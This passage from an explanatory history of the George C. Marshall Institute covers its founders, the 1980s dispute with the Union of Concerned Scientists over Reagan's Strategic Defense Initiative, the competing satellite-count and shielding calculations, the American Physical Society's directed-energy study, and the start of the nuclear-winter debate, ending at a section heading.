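# The George C. Marshall Institute and rival expert organisations in science disputes

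## Who founded the Marshall Institute, and what were they answering?

The George C. Marshall Institute was an American think tank that argued about science and public policy from 1984 until it closed in 2015. Three eminent physicists, Frederick Seitz, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, founded it to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's programme of research into defences against nuclear missiles. Many equally eminent physicists were calling SDI unworkable or dangerous. From 1989 the institute also disputed the scientific case for action on global warming, and it is now better known for that work, but it developed its methods in the dispute over SDI.

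### The shield and its opponents

Reagan announced the programme on 23 March 1983, at the end of a televised address on defence. Until then the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) credited that threat with preventing nuclear war for more than three decades, but found it sad to rely on. He asked the scientists who had produced nuclear weapons to find a means of making them "impotent and obsolete". He warned that this might take until the end of the century or longer, and that night he ordered research, not deployment. The next day Senator Edward Kennedy attacked the president's "reckless 'Star Wars' schemes", and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* (2012) the label stuck. The White House formally set up SDI in January 1984.

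Missile defence alarmed many specialists because of a doctrine called mutual assured destruction. Jastrow (1985), in *SDI*, a booklet for the institute, condemned this doctrine as cruel but explained it fairly. As long as neither superpower can stop the other's missiles, neither attacks, because each knows that it would be destroyed in return. If one side acquires an effective shield, it can strike first and rely on the shield to stop the retaliation. An imperfect shield raises a similar worry, since it would cope better with the few missiles left after a surprise attack than with a full salvo. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history highly critical of the institute, add that the side facing a shield has a reason to build more missiles so that enough get through, and perhaps even to attack before the shield is ready. Reagan conceded in his speech that defences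 paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Bateman (2023), in *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*, recounts that within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was also a legal obstacle. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised not to defend their national territory against missiles, and had limited themselves to two fixed, ground-based defence sites each. Reagan said his research would respect the treaty, but Bateman points out that testing and deploying defences in space would have broken it. A successful programme would therefore eventually have forced the United States to renegotiate the treaty or leave it.

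The best-known technical opposition came from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group founded in 1969. Its March 1984 report, *Space-Based Missile Defense*, called an effective shield unattainable, and The New York Review of Books printed excerpts. The reputations of its co-authors gave the report much of its force. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and had won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1967. Richard Garwin, of IBM, had drawn up the design of the first hydrogen bomb as a young man. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, was probably the most famous scientist in the country because of the television series *Cosmos*. Kurt Gottfried of Cornell and Henry Kendall of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were particle physicists who had helped found the UCS. The other co-authors included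 Noel Gayler, a retired admiral.

Reagan had appealed to the people who gave the country nuclear weapons, and two of them, Bethe and Garwin, said no. In a similar dispute in the 1960s, they had opposed Sentinel, a planned system of nuclear-armed interceptors. They argued that cheap dummy warheads would fool it and that the interceptors' own explosions would blind its radars. By 1977 the United States had no defence against ballistic missiles.

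Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, reports that most American scientists and engineers opposed SDI, chiefly because they thought it would destabilise deterrence. By May 1986 some 6,500 academic scientists had pledged not to seek or accept money from the programme. But the pledge expressed a judgement about policy as much as about engineering, and a chemist or biologist could sign it without having studied missile defence.

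### The founders

The three physicists on the other side were equally distinguished. Frederick Seitz, born in 1911, took his doctorate at Princeton under Eugene Wigner and helped to create solid-state physics, the study of how atoms behave in crystals and metals. His 1940 textbook, *The Modern Theory of Solids*, helped to unify the field. He was president of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on scientific questions, from 1962 to 1969, and then president of Rockefeller University until 1978. He received the National Medal of Science in 1973.

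Robert Jastrow was an astrophysicist who had founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and directed it until he retired. He wrote easily for general readers, and most of the institute's early arguments reached the public through his writing. William Nierenberg, a nuclear physicist, had worked on the atomic bomb project during the war and later directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in San Diego, one of the main American centres for ocean research. He had also headed Jason, a panel of scientists that advises the government on defence. Garwin was also a member.

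The three men knew one another well. According to Oreskes and Conway, Jastrow and Nierenberg had gone to the same high school and both took doctorates at Columbia in the 1940s, while Nierenberg and Seitz had served together on Reagan's transition team. There are several rival explanations for why they took the side they did. Lahsen (2008) looks to culture and history for an explanation in *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse*, a study of the trio's later role in climate politics.

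The fourth member of the first board, Karl Bendetsen, was a retired businessman rather than a scientist. He had been chairman and chief executive of Champion International, a paper and timber company. In 1981, two years before Reagan's speech, he and Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, had set up the High Frontier Panel to promote defensive weapons in orbit. The panel presented its ideas to Reagan twice. Pentagon analysts, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found the proposal "unencumbered by practical engineering considerations or the laws of physics". Bendetsen's seat on the board connected the institute to a lobbying effort for space-based defence that had begun before SDI.

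### From a letter to an institute

Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg first acted together in a dispute with a different body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that gave Congress technical advice. In April 1984 the OTA released a background paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter expressed scepticism about using lasers and particle beams against missiles. The Defense Department asked the agency on 4 June to withdraw the paper, citing "serious errors". On 11 June the three men wrote to Senator John Warner, who chaired the Senate subcommittee on strategic forces, in support of the department's complaint.

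The fullest account of this episode comes from one of the parties. Simon Worden, an Air Force officer on the staff of SDI's director, described it in a letter to Physics Today, *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986). By his telling, the department proposed a review panel acceptable to both sides, but the OTA refused and consulted its own reviewers, who were already on record against SDI. Worden contrasted them with the "three distinguished experts" who had written to Warner, and identified each by his posts (Jastrow at the Goddard Institute, Nierenberg at Scripps and Jason, Seitz at the academy and Rockefeller). In Garwin's earlier version, an independent committee had looked into the matter, and a general who had helped to draw up SDI's technical plan had judged the Pentagon's critique incompetent. Worden replied that the general had seen only a press release when he objected. The three experts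 were not detached observers either, since Seitz chaired SDI's official advisory board, at least by the time the institute was founded.

Worden's list of posts shows that the three men were contributing their reputations. Any senator could understand "former president of the National Academy of Sciences", though very few could judge an estimate of laser brightness. A *credibility anchor* is an expert body or eminent scientist whose word lets outsiders accept a technical claim they cannot check. Seitz and Bethe were both anchors, and so was the OTA, which Congress had created to serve as one for its members. An anchor's value depends on outsiders believing that it would have answered differently if the facts had been different, which is why Worden and Garwin said so much about who had picked the reviewers and what those reviewers had thought beforehand.

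Later in 1984 Jastrow decided that the UCS needed a more organised answer. He brought in Seitz as chairman, with Nierenberg and Bendetsen on the board, and the George C. Marshall Institute opened with an office in New York. This was *counter-mobilization*, which means organising experts to answer other experts who have already entered a public dispute. The UCS had organised first, and it used advertising as well as calculations. Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* describes the $90,000 campaign it ran against SDI in the spring of 1985, which included a television commercial in which a small boy with a teddy bear sings "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" until an explosion fills the screen.

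The institute's stated purpose was to "raise the level of scientific literacy of the American people" in fields that bear on national security and other public concerns. *Seeds of doubt against climate science*, a 2010 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, said the institute's goal was to defend SDI, which it pursued "by exaggerating the Soviet threat and by attacking the credibility of SDI's opponents". As an example, the piece cited a 1987 article, published four years before the Soviet Union dissolved, in which Jastrow wrote that America had five years before Soviet superiority would bring defeat.

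The institute's own 1985 booklet supports the critics' view of its goal. Jastrow opened by telling readers that their government had kept them defenceless for thirteen years as a matter of policy, and he argued for one side throughout, but his advocacy had technical content. He discussed the methods the Soviets might use to defeat a shield, such as polished missiles, protective coatings, decoy balloons and "space mines" that would shadow American satellites, and gave a physical reason why each would fail or cost too much.

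The booklet also answered a claim somewhat different from Reagan's. Jastrow agreed with the critics that a perfect defence was unattainable, but denied that a defence had to be perfect. He argued that if it stopped four warheads in five, most American missiles, submarines and bombers would survive a first strike and could destroy the Soviet Union in return. Soviet planners would know this and would not attack. He thought a two-layer system using small homing projectiles rather than lasers could stop nine in ten by the early 1990s for about $60 billion, give or take 50 per cent.

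This is a serious argument that a shield would strengthen retaliation, but Reagan had hoped to escape from retaliation altogether. He insisted at one point that the research was meant to find "a way of protecting people, not missiles". A defence that stopped ninety of a hundred warheads headed for American cities would fail to achieve Reagan's aim but might achieve Jastrow's. The UCS and the institute could therefore each be right about the aim it had chosen to address, and much of the debate did not address the other side's argument. Soviet specialists seem to have taken a position between the two. Bateman reports that they judged a leakproof shield impossible, while some Kremlin analysts still feared that a partial one would weaken the Soviet deterrent. That fear supports Jastrow's view that a leaky defence would matter to Moscow, but it equally supports the concern that such a defence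 would make the nuclear balance less stable.

### Seminars and airtime

The institute sought an audience outside the scientific journals. It planned "readable" reports, books and films, and offered journalists and congressional staff training seminars on missile defence technologies. Jastrow wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* and for the conservative monthly *Commentary* (1984), where he disputed the UCS's estimates, including the number of satellites a shield would need. The institute also pressed reporters to balance their coverage of SDI by giving its views equal time.

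In 1986 public television stations were preparing to show a UCS programme about SDI that Jastrow considered one-sided. The Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule dating from 1949, required broadcasters who covered a controversial public issue to present contrasting views on it. The Institute wrote to stations across the country, warning that if they aired the programme they might have to provide time for a reply. Jastrow later reported with pleasure that very few had shown it. His report is weak evidence that the letters worked, since he had an interest in the result and stations drop programmes for many reasons. If the letters did work, they reduced debate on television, because viewers who might have heard both sides saw neither the programme nor a reply.

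Oreskes and Conway object that fairness cannot require equal time for unequal views, and they contrast the 6,500 scientists who had signed the pledge with an institute made up of Jastrow and two colleagues. The comparison has some force, because equal airtime would have hidden from viewers how lopsided professional opinion was. It is weaker evidence of who was right about the engineering. Oreskes and Conway themselves note that nobody had ever built a working orbital defence, so both sides were relying on projections. They say this made SDI different from the earlier dispute about tobacco, where plentiful evidence already tied smoking to disease.

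### Two authorities, opposite answers

People outside physics could not settle the question by trusting the most eminent scientists, because those scientists disagreed. A newspaper reader in 1985 with no means of judging lasers or orbits might sensibly have tried this. But a Nobel laureate who helped build the atomic bomb would have told her that the shield could not work, and a former president of the National Academy of Sciences would have told her that a useful one could be in place within ten years.

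She could try other rules. Counting heads favours the UCS, though most of the scientists counted had not worked on missile defence. Counting only specialists would exclude people on both sides, since Seitz was an expert on crystals and Sagan on planets, and it would not separate Nierenberg from Garwin, who had both advised the government as members of the Jason panel. If she asks who has a stake in the answer, she finds Seitz's position with SDI on one side and a paid advertising campaign on the other. One correspondent in Physics Today wrote that "each side appears to be right" in accusing the other of replacing scientific discussion with political discussion.

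The remaining option was to check the calculations. In the same issue, two readers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology checked one disputed point, how much weight a coating against lasers would add to a Soviet missile. They used the equation and figures that Garwin had published, and their result favoured Jastrow. A trained physicist could do this in an evening, but the people both organisations were trying to win over through magazines and television could not, so they had to trust someone else's answer.

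## Whose calculations about a space-based missile shield were right?

Most of the disputed calculations concerned the *boost phase*, the first minutes of a missile's flight, when its engines are burning and all its warheads are still aboard. Hitting the missile during this phase can destroy ten warheads with one shot, before they separate and become hard to tell from decoys. Because the Earth is round, the weapon has to fire from space, and because satellites in low orbit keep moving, most of them are over the wrong part of the planet at any moment. The cost of a shield therefore depends heavily on how many satellites it needs. Estimates published in 1984 ranged from 90 to 2,400.

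### Counting the satellites

In a 1984 paper for the Office of Technology Assessment, Ashton Carter estimated that a defence against Soviet missiles would need 160 laser satellites. He assumed that each satellite carried a 20-megawatt chemical laser, powered by the reaction of hydrogen with fluorine, and a ten-metre mirror to focus the beam. This laser would need 6.6 seconds to destroy a sturdy missile from 4,000 kilometres away, but only 1.7 seconds from half that distance, because the same energy would fall on a quarter of the area. Carter took the shorter distance as typical and allowed 150 seconds for the engagement, so each laser could destroy about 90 missiles. The Soviet Union had 1,400 missiles, so the defence needed 15 lasers within range. Only about one satellite in eleven would be in the right place when the attack came, so the whole fleet had to be about eleven times as large.

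The UCS had started from similar lasers and reached 2,400 satellites. Jastrow attacked that figure in *Commentary* in December 1984, and the UCS scientists and Carter answered him there the following March. (The Reagan Library holds the article and the replies in *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)*, a folder of administration papers.) By then the UCS had lowered its estimate twice. It first cut the figure to 800, in testimony to Congress. By Jastrow's account, the UCS panel had put all the Soviet missiles at one spot, although the real missile fields stretched along a 5,000-mile arc. The calculation therefore left idle many satellites that could have fired at missiles near either end of the arc.

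The second correction, to 300, was needed because the panel had overlooked that some satellites would be much closer to their targets than others and could destroy them sooner. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) used the new figure in their Scientific American article, *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*. They assumed missiles would be twice as tough as Carter had, which accounts for most of the gap between their 300 and his 160.

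Jastrow did his own check by pinning a sheet of celluloid to a map of the northern hemisphere at the North Pole and turning it to imitate the Earth's rotation. He found that 200 satellites would be enough. He then reported that computer studies at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had reduced the number to 90, or perhaps 45 in lower orbits. The UCS scientists pointed to a Livermore report by C. T. Cunningham that gave a figure of 120 satellites if the missiles were all in one place. Cunningham had assumed missiles half as tough as those in the baseline used by the Fletcher panel, which drew up SDI's technical plan for the Defense Department.

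In 1986 Worden, the SDI officer, claimed in Physics Today that Garwin had lowered his estimate to 79 satellites, and cited a letter and draft paper of January 1985. In his published reply, Garwin disputed what Worden said about another of his results but did not challenge the figure of 79. Canavan and Hammond (1988), in *Constellation Sizing for Modest Directed Energy Platforms*, put the number at about 50, even with missiles as tough as those in the UCS article and only 100 seconds to hit them. Neither man was neutral, since Gregory Canavan, of the Los Alamos laboratory, was one of SDI's most active technical defenders and John Hammond ran its directed-energy office. They also assumed a laser that could swing from one target to the next in a tenth of a second. Still, their method was open to inspection, and nobody on either side returned to estimates of thousands of satellites.

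Jastrow was therefore right that the UCS's original count was too high, by a factor of eight according to the UCS's own later estimate. He was also right that the UCS had miscalculated the weight of the accelerator for a weapon that would fire a beam of hydrogen atoms. The UCS had said 40,000 tons, and the correct figure was about 25. The UCS scientists conceded both errors and said they had publicly corrected them within five weeks. They added that the 25 tons did not include the much heavier magnets needed to widen and aim the beam.

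Every error Jastrow had found made the shield look bigger and costlier. He did not accuse the UCS of deliberate deceit, but thought that physicists check a surprising answer with great care and an expected one a little less. This is a plausible account of how honest people make mistakes, but it applies equally to the other side. Albert Petschek, also of Los Alamos, wrote in Physics Today that Canavan had for a long time averaged the wrong quantity in his own calculations, an error that favoured the defence, though seldom by more than 20 per cent. General John Toomay, the deputy director of the Fletcher panel, found several false statements in the Pentagon's critique of Carter, and the ones Garwin quoted all made the shield look better. One was the claim that techniques already identified would ensure the satellites' survival, which Toomay called "simply untrue".

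### The square-root rule

The number of satellites needed against 1,400 missiles mattered less than how that number would grow if the Soviet Union built more. Carter had said doubling the missiles would double the satellites needed. Jastrow called this a serious error and cited work at Los Alamos showing that the number of satellites grows only as the square root of the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles require only twice as many satellites. Each satellite would cost a billion dollars or more, so the rate of growth could decide which side went bankrupt first.

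The square-root rule follows from a simple argument. Suppose M missiles are spread evenly over a very large area and N satellites pass low overhead.

- Each satellite has M/N missiles to destroy.
- The time it spends on each missile is proportional to the square of the distance. With more satellites, each covers a smaller patch of ground, and the average squared distance falls in proportion to 1/N.
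- Each satellite's total working time is therefore proportional to M/N × 1/N, or M/N².

The missiles' burn time determines the time available. To keep M/N² constant, N has to grow as the square root of M.

If all the missiles are in one place, extra satellites still share out the targets but are no closer to them on average. The working time is therefore proportional to M/N, and the fleet has to grow in proportion to the number of missiles. The same is true if a laser spends most of its time turning from one target to the next, because a turn takes just as long when the satellite is closer to the missiles.

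Each rule is therefore correct for some hypothetical Soviet missile deployment. Carter replied to Jastrow that the square-root rule would hold only if the missiles were spread uniformly over an enormous area and the satellites flew at the same height as the missiles. Garwin took up the problem in a 1985 paper in Nature. He summarised it in Physics Today, writing that square-root scaling can appear only when the satellites or the missiles are thinly spread, and that it applied in no case of practical interest. Worden nevertheless wrote that Garwin had "verified" the rule, which Garwin denied.

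Bethe, the most eminent of the UCS scientists, and Petschek of Los Alamos came from opposite camps and together produced the most persuasive calculation. They worked out how fast the fleet would have to grow as the number of missiles rose, and expressed the answer as an exponent, where 0.5 means the square root and 1 means simple proportion. If a laser could switch targets in a tenth of a second, the exponent was about 0.6 against 1,400 missiles and 0.7 against 3,000. At half a second it rose to between 0.8 and 0.95, and at three seconds it was practically 1. Canavan and Hammond later reached a similar result, with an exponent of 0.7 to 0.8 for the most powerful lasers and nearly proportional growth for weaker ones. "Neither limit is completely appropriate," they wrote. Jastrow and Worden had presented the most favourable limit, the square root, as the general rule. Carter's simple proportion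 was too pessimistic for a very fast laser and about right for a slow one.

Jastrow illustrated the square-root rule with a fleet of 100 satellites that stops four missiles in five. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would need five times its 1,400 missiles, or 7,000, to land as many as it could with no shield, and that the United States could then respond with "only 100 additional satellites". The square root of five is about 2.24, so the rule calls for 124 more. With an exponent of 0.75, the United States would need about 234 more, and with simple proportion it would need 400.

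The example also has a problem unrelated to the exponent. If the original 100 satellites can destroy at most 1,120 missiles, the Soviet Union needs only another 1,120, not 5,600, to get 1,400 through. And if the United States enlarges its fleet until it again stops four in five, now out of 7,000, 1,400 missiles still arrive.

The UCS scientists answered with an equally carefully chosen example: 3,000 small, fast-burning missiles clustered together, which would be exposed for 40 seconds instead of 150 and cost about $50 billion. Scaling up Cunningham's 120 satellites in proportion, they got 964, which would cost about $1 trillion at Jastrow's own price. Clustering is the worst case for the defence, but even under the square-root rule, the same figures would give about 340 satellites at a cost of $340 billion. The shorter burn adds more to the number of satellites needed than the extra missiles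 do.

Burn time mattered at least as much as the scaling rule. In his Office of Technology Assessment paper, Carter cited studies for the Defense Department which found that a missile about the size of the American MX could finish burning in under a minute, at a height of 80 to 90 kilometres, if it gave up a quarter of its payload. Jastrow reasonably replied that the "bus", the small vehicle that releases the warheads one by one, would still have to climb out of the atmosphere before releasing decoys, and was at least as fragile as the missile. That would give a defender extra time, but by Carter's estimate only 10 to 15 seconds, and several smaller buses could replace one large one. Cunningham himself later studied newer, faster-burning Soviet missiles. According to a press report in the Reagan Library's files, he warned that SDI's weapons would have much less time and might face twice as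 many buses. The SDI officials who had ordered the study accepted his technical assumptions but thought the Soviets would need longer to make the changes.

### Eight tons of shielding

The dispute over shielding was narrower, and a simple calculation can settle most of it. Jastrow had written that if the Soviets protected their largest missile, the SS-18, with eight tons of heat-resistant coating, the extra weight would force them to remove all its warheads. Garwin replied that the loss would be far smaller. Both used the rocket equation, according to which the speed a rocket stage gains equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its mass before the burn to its mass afterwards.

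For a two-stage missile with Jastrow's figures, in kilograms and metres per second, the equation is:

6,700 = 2,300 × ln[(200,000 + P + S₁ + S₂) / (55,000 + P + S₁ + S₂)] + 2,800 × ln[(40,000 + P + S₂) / (4,000 + P + S₂)]

P is the payload, S₁ the shielding on the first stage and S₂ the shielding on everything above it. The missile has to reach 6,700 metres per second to hit its target, so adding shielding reduces the payload it can carry.

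With no shielding, the payload P is 7,650 kilograms. Jastrow spread his eight tons of shielding (about 7,300 kilograms) over the whole missile, with 4,250 on the first stage and 3,050 above. That cuts P to 4,100 kilograms, a loss of about ten warheads at 350 kilograms each, which is all the missile carried. Garwin put the whole eight tons on the first stage. With Jastrow's figures, the loss is about 820 kilograms, or a little over two warheads. Garwin, whose figures for the rocket were slightly different, got three. The losses differ because P and S₂ appear in the equation only as a sum, so each kilogram of shielding on the upper part displaces a kilogram of payload, while the missile drops its first-stage shielding when that stage burns out.

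Garwin's arithmetic was correct, but he calculated the effect of shielding only the missile's first stage, while Jastrow's book considered shielding the whole missile. Garwin's calculation was less useful because a designer who wanted to leave one stage unshielded would choose the first. That stage burns in the thickest part of the atmosphere, where lasers have the most trouble reaching it. In an analysis that Jastrow cited in Physics Today, the Martin Marietta Corporation called shielding the first stage alone "not a logical Soviet response" and calculated that shielding the whole missile would mean a loss of 9.2 warheads.

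Garwin then obtained the rest of Martin Marietta's charts from the SDI office, and one of them weakened Jastrow's conclusion. It showed that the missile could keep four or five warheads if the Soviets also trimmed the bus and left out the fuel it no longer needed. Garwin also doubted that the missile would need eight tons of shielding. He estimated that a good carbon coating weighing 1,200 kilograms could absorb the heat of the proposed laser. With that weight spread over the missile as in Jastrow's calculation, the equation gives a loss of fewer than two warheads.

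Both men made errors on this question. In May 1984 Jastrow insisted that weight added anywhere on the missile reduces the payload by the same amount, which his own later equation contradicts. Garwin answered with a chart based on a wrong ratio between the masses of the stages, and withdrew it in 1986, writing that "the error is my own". Jastrow was right about eight tons spread over an SS-18. The rocket equation cannot be used to determine how thick the coating would have to be, because that depends on materials and lasers.

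### The physicists' own society steps in

In November 1983 the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body of American physicists, decided to commission its own study of lasers and particle beams. It was offering itself as a source that both camps might trust. The Pentagon's research chief endorsed the idea, and the head of SDI promised cooperation. The chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had shared the 1981 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. The study group also included scientists from the Sandia weapons laboratory, the Air Force Weapons Laboratory and the military academy at West Point.

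The group's access to secret data led to a long delay in publishing its report. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) recounts that the group submitted what it thought was an unclassified text in September 1986. In December the SDI office told the group that about half of it was secret. The group went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph, replacing some passages with its own calculations or with references to open literature. In March 1987 it rejected a censored version, and it got some of the deleted material restored before the APS published the 424-page report on 23 April.

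In *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues reached a less sweeping conclusion than the UCS. They wrote that nobody yet knew enough to decide whether the necessary improvements were possible, and that "a decade or more of intensive research" would be needed to make an informed decision, but they did not call a shield unattainable. They estimated that the pulses of one leading type of laser had to become 10,000 times more energetic. Particle beams needed a hundredfold increase in voltage. All the parts also had to improve together, because a powerful laser is of little use without a mirror that can survive its beam.

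Canavan attacked the report within weeks, and he had found a real mistake. According to the summary, the output of chemical lasers had to rise by at least a factor of 100. But the body of the report gave the power already achieved as more than one megawatt and the target was about 20 megawatts, so the factor should have been 20. The two chairmen called this a clerical error in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*. They blamed secrecy rules that had changed during the seven months of review, and they corrected the figure in the final version. They added that the record-holding laser could not be scaled up much further, so the real starting point was a design that nobody had yet demonstrated.

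Canavan raised nine other points in the same exchange, and most of them depended on what kind of system each side assumed. The APS group said that a ground-based laser would need an average power of a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Canavan said this was at least 50 times too high. The group had assumed a single laser, with mirrors in orbit to relay its beam, while Canavan assumed that 50 to 100 lasers would share the work. The chairmen answered that each of those lasers would need its own relay mirrors, and five to seven copies at different sites in case of cloud.

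The two sides again agreed about the equation for shielding. Canavan assumed a coat of two grams per square centimetre and concluded that a missile would keep 30 to 50 per cent of its warheads. The chairmen assumed one gram and got 60 to 70 per cent. They wrote that there was "no disagreement on the basic physics", but that the values people chose for the equations could still produce large differences.

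Russell Seitz, not to be confused with the institute's chairman, Frederick Seitz, made a cruder attack in The Wall Street Journal in July 1987. The APS group had mentioned that the complete Hubble Space Telescope cost about $1.2 billion. Russell Seitz treated this as the price of the telescope's main mirror, which had cost about $5 million to make, even after the group's chairmen had explained the difference to him. Canavan lent the charge some support by writing of calculations "off by factors of 2ⁿ", with n as high as 20, which would be a factor of about a million. The group's chairmen replied that their study contained no cost estimates. Canavan also wrote a commentary that year with an F. Seitz, presumably Frederick.

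Canavan had shown that the group made a careless mistake in the part of its report that most people would read, but not that its main finding was wrong. A weapon that is too weak by a factor of 20 is still not ready. According to the chairmen, the SDI office itself accepted the group's description of the existing technology, though it called many of the group's conclusions "unduly pessimistic". The "decade or more" was a considered judgement that nobody could derive from an equation, but it is good evidence because a politically mixed panel reached it unanimously.

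### Could the satellites survive?

Jastrow had written in *Commentary* that the whole plan "rested on this one point", the number of satellites. The UCS scientists objected that the satellites' ability to survive an attack was at least as important. They had much the stronger case about survival, and it did not depend on either of the numbers they had got wrong.

A satellite follows a predictable path, and its large mirror is very delicate. Bethe and colleagues imagined an enemy satellite moving along the same orbit in the opposite direction and releasing a cloud of pellets. The pellets would hit the American satellite at about 16 kilometres per second, fast enough for a one-ounce pellet to pierce 15 centimetres of steel. The Soviets could also set off space mines beside all the American satellites at once, just before launching their missiles. Jastrow's lower satellite count makes this problem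 worse, because each satellite in a fleet of 90 is a more valuable target than one in a fleet of 300.

Some of SDI's own supporters agreed. Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, warmly admired Jastrow's article, but the UCS scientists quoted him as saying that lasers in space "could be destroyed in advance of an attack". The report by Bloembergen and colleagues called the survival of space-based equipment "highly questionable at present". It added that a laser too weak to stop missiles could still blind satellites, which are more fragile and stay in view for much longer. Progress on the weapon would therefore also help the attacker, probably sooner than it helped the defender.

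Decoys were the other large problem. Outside the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so a missile that survives the boost phase can surround its warheads with dozens of empty balloons. Jastrow, who admitted that he was no expert on such tricks, passed on a friend's suggestion to hit each balloon with a pulse of laser light and see how sharply it recoils. An empty balloon would recoil more than one with a warhead inside. The principle is sound, but the APS group found that methods of this kind existed only as concepts and early experiments. It estimated that the Soviet Union could send up half a million objects or more, and that 100,000 would remain even if the first layer of the defence destroyed 80 per cent of the missiles.

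The UCS had weaker grounds for calling the shield "unattainable" than for describing these difficulties. Its scientists had identified unsolved problems and had good reasons to expect the attacker's countermeasures to be cheaper. But "unattainable" was a forecast about decades of engineering on both sides, and the APS group, which had seen more classified information and had more time, declined to make it.

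### What came of it

The APS asked its group to study only lasers and particle beams, so the study did not test the system that the institute came to favour. Jastrow had already preferred small homing projectiles to lasers in his 1985 booklet, and in 1987 a technical panel of the institute argued that the United States could deploy a missile defence in the 1990s. While the APS group was working, SDI shifted its near-term plans towards projectiles, which meant that part of the study covered weapons the programme no longer planned to build first.

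Projectiles had a great advantage over laser weapons because they already existed. On 10 June 1984 an Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead more than 100 miles up, and both Jastrow and the UCS scientists cited the test. The UCS scientists thought such weapons had promise later in a missile's flight but not in the boost phase. A projectile moves at less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so it has to start close to its target, and the defender needs a great many of them. If the missile burned out inside the atmosphere, friction with the air would also blind the projectile's sensors.

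*Near-term boost-phase defense sensitivities*, a later Los Alamos paper, estimated that about a quarter of the warheads on Soviet silo-based and large mobile missiles would get through the boost phase against a first-generation system of this sort. Missiles on small single launchers would probably get through as well. A leak of one quarter is close to the one in five that Jastrow would have accepted, but it amounts to 2,500 warheads from an arsenal of 10,000.

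The programme never put laser stations, particle-beam stations or homing interceptors into service in orbit. The working defence of American territory came instead from a technique the Army had tested in 1984, in which an interceptor launched from the ground hits a warhead in the middle of its flight. Jastrow's forecast of a two-layer shield by the early 1990s was therefore wrong. This does not prove that such a shield was impossible, because the threat it was meant to meet ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

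The boost-phase argument resumed on a smaller scale once planners had North Korea in mind. In a 2004 paper that the Marshall Institute put on its website, Canavan argued that a fleet of interceptors tailored to one small region would cost far less than people believed. Twenty years earlier, Carter had remarked that if an enemy crowded its missiles too closely together, the defender could choose orbits that favoured that spot. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2005) published a critique that traced Canavan's savings to lighter interceptors, cheaper satellites and a smaller fleet, all factors familiar from the 1980s debate.

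In 2025 President Donald Trump's Iron Dome for America initiative, later renamed Golden Dome, revived the idea of putting interceptors in orbit. *Space-Based Boost-Phase Interception*, a study by the Marine Corps officer Rehnstrom, explains the appeal much as Jastrow might have. A large attack could overwhelm the existing ground-based defence, while a rising missile is hot, predictable and still carrying all its warheads. But there is so little time to hit it that interceptors on land or aircraft would have to be stationed close to hostile territory, which is why planners are again looking to space.

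## What did the institute have to do with the case against nuclear winter?

In the same years, physicists were also arguing about what a nuclear war would do to the weather. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) traces the idea to the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen and his American colleague John Birks, who predicted in 1982 that nuclear explosions could set fire to enough forest to dim the sunlight for months. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, then worked out what would happen if cities burned too. Turco named the result "nuclear winter". The idea mattered for SDI because even if the shield stopped most warheads, the few that got through might be enough to cause a nuclear winter.

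### From burning cities to frozen fields

Sagan explained the process to general readers in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article for the journal Foreign Affairs. A warhead that explodes less than a kilometre above a city starts fires over a wide area. Burning oil, plastics and wood give off black smoke, which rises into the troposphere, the layer of air where weather happens. If the fires merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air can carry soot into the stratosphere above. The soot absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it and cooling the ground below.

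How long the cold lasts depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain clears smoke from the troposphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay there for years. Sagan also said that the heated air would change the winds and carry fine particles across the equator. Atmospheric weapons tests had no such effect, he explained, because the superpowers had spread them over many years and held them over deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

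The TTAPS paper, published in Science on 23 December 1983, calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C, a fall of up to about 35 degrees. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT, or about 80 Hiroshima bombs. The paper also found that a war of only 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the world's strategic arsenal, would cause months of frost, even in summer, if every warhead hit a city.

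The simple model behind these figures treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above a planet with no oceans. Real oceans store heat and would keep the coasts warmer, and real winds would spread the smoke unevenly. The modellers knew this, and according to LitCharts' summary of Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, they mentioned the moderating effects of oceans and rain from the beginning.

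### Parade before Science

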